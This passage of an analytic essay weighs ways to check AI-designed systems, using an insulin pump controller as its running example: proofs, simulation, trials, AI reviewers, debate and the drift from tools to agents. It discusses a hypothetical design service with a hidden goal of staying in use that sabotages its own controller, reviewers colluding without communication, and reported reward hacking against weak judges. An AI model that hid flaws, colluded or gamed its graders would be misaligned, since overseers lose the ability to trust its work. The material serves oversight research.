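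A more basic limit is that a program can avoid crashing and still give the wrong answer. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this sort, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for. To prove that a program has no such errors, someone must first write the rule down, which is sometimes possible. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard.

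A proof also doesn't cover the things around the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by a programmer who writes as kirancodes, describes an attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. Over a weekend, Claude ran 105 million fuzz tests on the library and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and it found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had written any theorems about. Hardware can also differ from its model. Alan Coopersmith (2026), writing on a security mailing list, recalled that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that behaved differently from everyone's models of them.

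A pump company could probably prove today that its control program never crashes and never orders more than the permitted dose. Such a proof would rule out many dangerous controllers, including some whose dangers no engineer would have noticed.

### When the specification is wrong

The dose limit for the pump could look like this:

$$\sum_{s=t-59}^{t} \text{dose}(s) \le 3 \text{ units, for every minute } t \text{ and every possible series of sensor readings}$$

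A controller that never delivers insulin satisfies it, and so does one that delivers 3 units every hour through the night. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so those doses would build up and could kill a sleeping patient, even though the proof is valid.

The engineers could require instead that the patient's blood sugar never fall below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The proof then needs a model of the patient. Suppose the model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 20 and 60 milligrams. At a reading of 180, the controller can prove that a dose of 1.83 units is safe, because

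$$180 - 1.83 \times 60 \approx 70$$

If exercise has made the patient more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers blood sugar by 80, the same dose brings it down to about 33, which is a medical emergency. The proof is again correct, but the model it relies on does not cover this patient.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe these as two questions that no proof checker can settle: whether the model matches the real system, and whether the specification matches what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the subject being difficult, but their examples are convincing. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced roughly the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Another AI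 system translated a deliberately false piece of arithmetic, which began with $3^x = 5$, into Lean and added the condition that $x$ be a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the false conclusion became provable.

These translation errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. Human experts also make these mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

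Proof therefore moves a design service's selection problem from the simulator to the specification, because the search will exploit whatever the specification leaves out. If controllers that give insulin aggressively score better, and the only limit is 3 units an hour, the search will favour controllers that give close to 3 units an hour.

The company can use this tendency before it builds anything, by asking the service for the most harmful controller that still satisfies the specification. If that controller delivers 3 units every hour all night, the engineers learn about the missing rule without having to think of it themselves. They can add the rule and ask again. This works only for harms that the service can detect with some other model or measure, so it would find a build-up of insulin more easily than an effect of exercise that its patient model doesn't include.

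### Checks short of proof

Exhaustive testing is nearly as strong as proof when the number of cases is small. A glucose sensor that reports whole numbers from 40 to 400 has 361 possible readings. If the controller looked only at the last two readings, engineers could try all 130,321 combinations in seconds. If it looked at the last 12, there would be about $5 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 150 trillion years. Exhaustive testing has one advantage over proof because it runs the actual program on the actual chip, so nobody has to trust a model of either.

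Simulation can cover far more complicated situations, but only a sample of them, and it relies on a model. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetic patients as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. The selection arithmetic applies here too, because a search over a million controllers can easily find one that suits those 300 patients and few others. The company could keep 100 of the patients out of the search and use them only once, to test the controller it selects.

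A physical trial doesn't rely on a model of the patient, so it is the best way to find out that the model is wrong. But it covers very few cases. If a trial of $n$ patients produces no deaths, the true death rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A one-year trial with 300 patients therefore can't rule out a risk of 1% a year. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients.

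Trials can also show that the specification was mistaken. The ACCORD trial, which reported in 2008, compared intensive treatment of blood sugar with standard treatment in about 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes. Many doctors expected bringing blood sugar closer to normal to save lives. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after 257 people had died in that group, against 203 in the standard group. A controller that held blood sugar near normal would have passed any proof or simulation that took near-normal blood sugar as the goal.

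Expert judgement comes last because it gets weaker as designs get further from what the experts know. It can also miss simple errors. Three of the papers that OpenAI released in October have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. AI reviewers might do better if they don't share the mistakes of the system they review. The company still has to rely on human judgement somewhere, because only people can decide whether 70 milligrams is the right threshold or whether the patient model leaves out something important. The stronger checks reduce the number of such decisions and make them explicit. An engineer who couldn't have written the controller may still be able to judge a page of requirements for it.

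### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed to organise the safety of advanced AI around this kind of checking. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the output meets the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is out of reach, the certificate can give a limit on the probability of harm:

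$$P_M(\text{specification violated} \mid \text{output}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $M$ is the world model. Each part of the framework can be more or less rigorous. A world model could be anything from a learned simulator to a set of physical laws, and a verifier could produce anything from test results to a full proof.

Verification is better suited to a design service than to most AI systems, because a finished controller doesn't change while a verifier examines it and is far smaller than the neural network that produced it. The verifier can also ignore how the network works and what goals it might have, as long as the specification rules out every harm the design could do.

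The main objection is that $\epsilon$ covers only what happens inside the model. If $\delta$ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the probability of harm could be as high as roughly $\epsilon + \delta$. A proof that $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the patient model is badly wrong. Nobody can prove a value for $\delta$.

Andrew Dickson developed this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model well enough for a proof to give much assurance. Even with a good model, people would have to measure the starting conditions accurately, and a certificate about a physical device holds only while the device matches its description. He also doubted that AI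 would improve these models enough in time to help.

Supporters can answer that a safety model needn't be complete, because it only has to avoid underestimating the harm. For example, the model could assume that every patient is as sensitive to insulin as the most sensitive patient on record. That gives a trustworthy limit, but the controller becomes so cautious that it may leave most patients' blood sugar too high. It is hard to say what the most pessimistic assumption would be for a plan to reduce diabetes deaths across a country, and a model that allowed for every possibility would reject every plan. The framework therefore seems to work well for devices and software but poorly for the threats that motivated it.

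ARIA tested part of the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical areas. One strand would have funded a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the approach needed. ARIA cancelled that strand's second phase in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had improved so fast that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help.

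ARIA then concentrated on tools for mathematical assurance and their application to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. After almost three years, Dalrymple handed over the role of director to Nora Ammann and became an adviser (ARIA, 2026).

Dalrymple's forecast seems right about writing proofs, given how far AI systems moved beyond that 3.6% in little more than a year. But the framework needs two other things besides easy proofs. Cybersecurity is also the area where world models are easiest to write, because engineers build processors to match a written description, and even there the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities went undetected. The new focus will probably produce useful tools for checking control programs without settling whether anyone can write a trustworthy model of a patient.

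### Designs with no good test

Biological designs are hard to check partly because people can't work out what they do by reading them, as with the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example. They can also change after release. Suppose that instead of a pump, the service proposes a gut bacterium that senses glucose and makes insulin. Engineers could test it in a dish and then in animals, but the bacteria would keep dividing and mutating inside each patient and might spread to people who don't have diabetes. A company couldn't recall them as it could a faulty pump, so the most informative trial may also be the most dangerous.

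Social plans are hard to test because people respond to them. If the service proposes a tax on sugar together with free pumps for low-income patients, food companies will change their recipes and politicians will change the tax. There is only one country to try the plan in. A trial in ten towns would help, but it wouldn't show how manufacturers would respond to a tax covering the whole national market, or what would happen if another country copied the scheme badly.

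The results of a long-term plan arrive too late to correct it. If a plan is meant to reduce deaths in 20 years, people have to judge it by an earlier sign, such as average blood sugar after one year. A search that optimises the early sign will find plans that improve it by any available means, and the ACCORD trial showed that such a sign can improve while deaths increase. Developers also have few results to learn from. If a service proposes one 20-year plan each year, there will be only one result by the time it makes its twenty-first proposal.

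Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap is probably growing partly because developers can reward a model automatically only when a machine can check its answer, so training improves a model's mathematics and programming fastest. The size of the gap is uncertain, because people can't easily measure how good an AI system is at tasks whose results they can't check.

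The gap could close if skill in checkable work carries over to work that people can't check, as Yudkowsky expects skills to do, but people would still have no good way to confirm that it had. A client who has used a service to design dozens of controllers, all of which passed their proofs and trials, has good reason to trust the next one. The same record is much weaker evidence about a 20-year public health plan, but the client may well trust the plan too.

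## Whether AI reviewers stay independent of what they review

When people can't judge a design themselves, they can ask other AI systems to look for faults. In section 20 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that a group of untrustworthy systems can still give trustworthy answers if its members can't collude. But reviewers that learned from the same material as the designer may overlook the same flaws even without colluding.

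### Why Drexler considers collusion fragile

Suppose the pump service does have a hidden goal of staying in use, and it designs a controller that slowly gets worse without updates. To fool the company, every reviewer that notices has to keep quiet. Drexler treats the reviewers as players in a game and lists five conditions that make keeping quiet a bad bet:

1. Many systems would have to take part.
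2. Collusion fails unless it is complete, so one honest reviewer can expose the flaw.
3. The systems have different histories and objectives, and some of them have the job of finding faults in the others' work.
4. Each system decides only once and can't see most of what the others do.
5. The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation, such as who else is reviewing the design.

In a 2022 essay on using superintelligence without collusion, Drexler disputes the common view that several superintelligent systems "would inevitably collude and act as one". A later version of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a sixth condition, that information flows between the systems only through a few channels.

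Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to create these conditions. Competing designers produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more of the bad ones. A frozen model that starts each job afresh gives consistent results and has no history of interacting with the other systems. Soares had objected that a service strong enough to matter would pose the whole safety problem by itself. Drexler replied that the collusion argument makes "no assumption that intelligence must be limited", because it relies on how the systems relate to one another.

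Diversity among AI reviewers can make it much less likely that all of them will join a deception. If ten reviewers would each join with 90% probability, and they decide independently, all ten join in only 35% of cases. If they are ten copies of one model with the same information, they effectively make one decision, so all ten join in 90% of cases. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information.

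One honest reviewer is enough only if the company investigates every objection, because a majority vote would overrule it nine to one. But investigating every objection takes a lot of work if reviewers raise false alarms, which they may do more often if they are rewarded for finding faults. If each of the ten independently objects to 10% of sound designs, about 65% of sound designs will attract at least one objection. That is manageable for a pump, because an engineer can run the simulator on the case the reviewer describes. For a public health plan, each objection might take months to settle.

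### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Now suppose that no system has a hidden goal. Five reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or 0.032%, about one flaw in 3,000. Shared faults undo this for a group of reviewers, just as they do for the answers of a single Predictor. If a blind spot affects all five in 10% of cases, the probability that they all miss the flaw is at least 10%, more than 300 times higher. Five more reviewers would reduce the first figure to about one in ten million, but if they had the same blind spot, the second would stay at 10%.

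Most real cases fall between these two. For two reviewers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both miss a flaw is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to examine a common piece of advice, which is to pick a reviewer from a different model family. They tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and data set. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different method of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.

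The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both miss rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%. A company may therefore do better with a much stronger reviewer from the same family than with a weaker one from another family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask two reviewers, separately, whether the controller can ever exceed 3 units in an hour and whether it always stays within 3 units. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they have certainly made a shared error. The check misses errors where both reviewers confidently give the same wrong answer and reject its opposite. Reviewers trained to be consistent make mostly errors of this kind.

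### How far language models' mistakes overlap

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models to about 12,000. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

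This means that as models improve, a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. It doesn't mean that reviewers get worse, because better models also make fewer mistakes.

Correlation also limits what a company gains from a larger panel. If $k$ reviewers have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

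independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items from each of three data sets, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main data set the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member. People often disagree about these sentences themselves, so some of the "errors" are probably matters of opinion, which makes the figures a rough guide to engineering review.

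Two other studies found even higher correlations on questions with numerical answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty estimates, each from a different model, would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Any social plan depends heavily on forecasts about what people will do, so these results are discouraging for the designs that most need AI review.

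*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that most of the leading models had very similar weaknesses across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. In the forecasting study, their correlation was 0.74. The studies used different model versions and tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a company can't assume that two models that are independent on one kind of work will be independent on another.

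Shared errors can also be fairly rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science problems, two of which the researchers discounted. The other four errors all came from a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer should have been per gram. A pump reviewer could make a similar mistake with milligrams and millimoles, since doctors record blood sugar in both.

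The most relevant experiment for a design service tested how well AI reviewers find faults in finished work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by a model from another company together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. A cheap outside reviewer offered no advantage over Claude. Even the best of these combinations missed about two errors in five, and the planted errors were ones that somebody had already thought of.

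### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that reviews a controller it designed may also favour its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The quality and order of the answers didn't explain this, and neither did telling the judge which model had written them.

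Other studies found a less uniform pattern. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrate themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that marked answers against a list of specific requirements, and found clear harmful favouritism towards their own answers in only three of 12 models. The favouritism was largest in GPT-5, with a ratio of 1.66 (1 would mean no favouritism), though the margin of error ran from 1.10 to 2.35. This suggests that a detailed specification helps keep a reviewer fair, but not always.

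A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is biased towards them. To separate these explanations, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer was known. Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. On 500 mathematics problems, in pairs where only one answer was correct, the strongest judge was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Judges made this mistake less often when they could reason at length before deciding.

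For a design service, the 86% matters more than the 97%, because the company needs a reviewer to catch the designer's mistakes, and the designer is a poor judge of its own work when it has made one. Using a related model as the reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

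### Debate before a weaker judge

A reviewer's verdict is hard to use if nobody can tell whether it is right. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. If one system claims that two large meals close together make the pump controller's doses build up, the engineers judging the debate only have to check that case instead of finding the flaw themselves. As in Hudson's scoring of competing advisers, one side gains what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

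Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help. This is evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but there were only two possible answers, so the judges' final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of groups using weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

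Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority abandoned its answer more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong. Drexler's single honest reviewer could be talked out of its objection in the same way, so reviewers should report before they see one another's opinions.

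*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of when debate helps. In its version of debate, one model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general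 rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a judge that only repeats the critic's view adds no independent check.

Developers can also use debate during training, when a system has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it learned to win with long arguments, which swayed the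 judge.

In this experiment, one model played both critic and solver. The two roles had opposed rewards but the same knowledge, so debate could expose only errors the model could recognise. Debate also fails to meet several of Drexler's conditions, since it involves only two systems, which are often copies of each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

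### Coordination without communication

Yudkowsky and other sceptics expect very capable systems to defeat Drexler's conditions. Yudkowsky argues that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, people are unlikely to find an arrangement that stops them. The systems wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others were likely to reason and cooperate if enough of them would do the same. They wouldn't need the same goals either. Two systems with different goals might each do better by accepting an even chance of achieving its own than by being switched off.

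The disagreement is easier to see in terms of one reviewer's choice. Let $r$ be what the reviewer gains by exposing a flaw, $g$ what it gains if the deception succeeds, and $s$ the probability that all the other reviewers keep quiet. If a failed deception is worth nothing to it, the reviewer does better by speaking up when

$$r > s\,g$$

If nine other reviewers each independently keep quiet 90% of the time, $s$ is about 0.39. Drexler's conditions are meant to make $s$ small. The sceptics think $s$ would be close to 1 among systems that can predict one another. They also think $g$ could be enormous for a system with ambitions about the whole future, while $r$ is only a better score.

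In a footnote to the 2019 report, Drexler argues that even if isolated systems could infer a great deal about the world, including that others like them exist, they would still conclude that deception was too risky. They would also infer that there are systems unlike them, with different knowledge and with roles as judges and competitors. Drexler agrees with the researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". In later discussion, Drexler added that the claim is only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute it. This is correct, but a company would still need to know whether its own arrangement prevents collusion.

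Nobody has measured $s$ for systems as capable as the ones in this argument. The measurements of shared error give some reason to doubt that today's models are as diverse as Drexler's third condition requires, and models trained on much of the public internet were probably also trained on text about how people plan to check them. But models can make the same mistakes without having a common aim. For example, two models could both be wrong about how long insulin lasts and still report every fault they detected.

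Yudkowsky also objects that systems built to catch one another's deceptions have to think about minds and deception. He would consider it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks only about an engineering problem and to raise an alarm if it starts thinking about anything else. A pump company could partly follow this advice by using Drexler's knowledge metering, since a reviewer that checks whether doses can build up overnight doesn't need to know that other reviewers exist. But a reviewer of a national diabetes plan has to know about people and their motives, because it has to predict how companies, politicians and patients will behave.

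## Whether developers and users will keep AI to proposals

Simulators, proofs and AI reviewers protect people only if somebody waits for the results before acting on a design. Waiting costs money, and a company can avoid it by letting the AI system carry out its own proposals. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that most users will end up doing this, even without the recommendation that Armstrong expected tools to make. Agents get more done because they don't wait for a person, and Gwern also expects them to become more intelligent than tools.

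### People as the slow step

The first argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share $h$ of the total time and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If human review takes 20% of the time spent on a task and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole task goes about 3.6 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision limits the speed-up to 2 times. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by replacing the reviewer, even with something that reviews less well.

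People may also come to add little to an AI's proposals. In "advanced chess", a person plays with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern expects reviewers in other fields to lose their skills in the same way, until they correct fewer mistakes than they make. Regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to AI that acts on its own, but the pressure for it would remain, because people want proposals for their results, as a driver wants directions in order to arrive.

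Amdahl's law also limits what a company gains by removing human reviewers. Suppose the pump takes 80 days to design, 20 to review and 300 to test on patients. Instant design would cut the total from 400 days to 320. Removing the reviewers as well would cut it to 300, which hardly seems worth the risk. Gwern's argument is much stronger for software and trading, where human review may be the only slow step.

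### Choosing what to compute and look up

The second argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can decide what to work on. Suppose a pump controller fails once a patient's sensitivity to insulin passes some threshold, and the service has to locate that threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing sensitivities at random would take on the order of 1,000 simulations. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take ten, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ from around $1/\epsilon$ to around $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

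Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and what to look up. A training algorithm can choose the most informative examples, and a system acting in the outside world can choose experiments. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it surpassed them by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. A tool trained only on experts' records will have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so their records don't show what those mistakes lead to. Such a tool may have no aims and still be dangerous because it fails outside routine use.

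Most of this is convincing, but Gwern counts what happens inside a computation as "action". The pump service can choose which patients to simulate, and for how long, without trying to change anything in the world, so a design service can have most of these advantages. Online searches are an intermediate case, since they reach other people's computers. Experiments on real patients are the clear exception, because the service has to wait for people to run them.

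Developers usually teach systems to make these choices by rewarding results. Such training made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to follow its grader, so a service could pick up similar aims along with the intelligence that Gwern describes.

### Is an agent always at least as good?

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so a tool's options are a subset of an agent's, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good:

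$$\max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{agent}}} V(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{tool}}} V(a)$$

The inequality holds for the best available option, but a trained system may not pick that option. Gwern's two conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing to train.

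The proof needs a further condition, which is that $V$ counts everything that matters to everyone affected. Suppose a service that only makes proposals is worth 100 a year to a company. An agent is worth 110, but has a 1% chance each year of doing 2,000 worth of harm to other people. Once we count the harm, the agent is worth

$$110 - 0.01 \times 2000 = 90$$

The agent could avoid the harm by never acting, but if its $V$ is the company's profit, it has no reason to. A restriction can also be valuable in itself. For example, hospitals might share more patient data with a service that can't act on it, and a regulator might approve such a service sooner.

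But if the company doesn't pay for the harm, it will still prefer the agent, by 110 to 100. So the proof doesn't show that agents are better overall, but Gwern's prediction about what people will buy holds up fairly well.

### Drexler on speed and strategy

Drexler has two replies to the claim that people slow things down. In the first, which concerns AI research, he distinguishes between participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means carrying out steps in the research process, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows, resource use and the capabilities of new components, so that people can intervene. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the development loop, so Drexler argues that research could keep both and still run at full speed.

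He limits this to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which don't have to affect the world directly. He leaves out products such as the pump, which raise different concerns. Even for basic research, monitoring avoids delay only if the loop doesn't wait for the monitors. If a system makes 100 changes a week and people can examine ten, the company must either let 90 through unexamined or slow down. It could have other AI systems examine the rest, but the value of their checks depends on how independent those systems are.

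Drexler's other reply distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions to AI where speed is crucial, as in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes and often have unclear criteria. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and people would lose little by choosing among them. In an emergency, they could make a quick, instinctive choice from the list. They could also approve a strategy in advance that includes fast responses, as American nuclear planners do. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

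The pump fits this division well. Its controller makes a tactical decision every few minutes, and nobody proposes that a doctor approve each dose. The company has months to decide which controller to build. The reply is weaker for emergencies. Somebody who picks from a list by instinct is not reviewing the options, and a flexible enough strategy can leave most of the important decisions to the AI. Long projects also involve thousands of small choices, and people could keep making the strategic ones while losing track of what the project is doing.

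Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagrees with Gwern on a different point. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that reinforcement learning adds little. He described GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as a predictor that took 99.9% of the computing, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. He doesn't deny that agents will be useful or that people will build them.

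Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against Barak's picture, although the timing alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. If Barak is right, the restriction is harder to maintain, because anyone with the predictor could make it an agent for a small fraction of what the predictor cost.

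### From chat to agents

For a few years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Karnofsky's expectation that AI would be a tool by default looked fairly accurate. The leading models had broad knowledge but could take few actions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers asked a chatbot for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, then copied the answers into a text editor. Because a person handled every proposal, even a general model worked much like a design service.

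The copying stopped in 2025. That February, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, which writes and edits files by itself. By mid-2026 its agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The tasks that the models could complete had also become much longer. In March 2024 the company's best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later its best model had the same success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that on tasks that take 12 hours.

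Businesses had also automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude by September 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. In early 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were choosing to allow more autonomy and that existing models could already handle more than they were given. Experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often.

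It is less clear whether people have kept the strategic decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it, which is close to what Drexler predicted. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) described research on roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. These results are compatible, since someone can decide what to do and still delegate work with serious consequences. Both come from users of Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sells agents.

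In Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026), Bengio calls the commercial pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". He adds that leaders at the main AI companies share many of his concerns but believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good.

### When the design is another AI

AI research is the hardest test of restricting AI to proposals, because there the service proposes new AI systems. Competition is also most intense in this field, and companies have published the most detailed figures on it.

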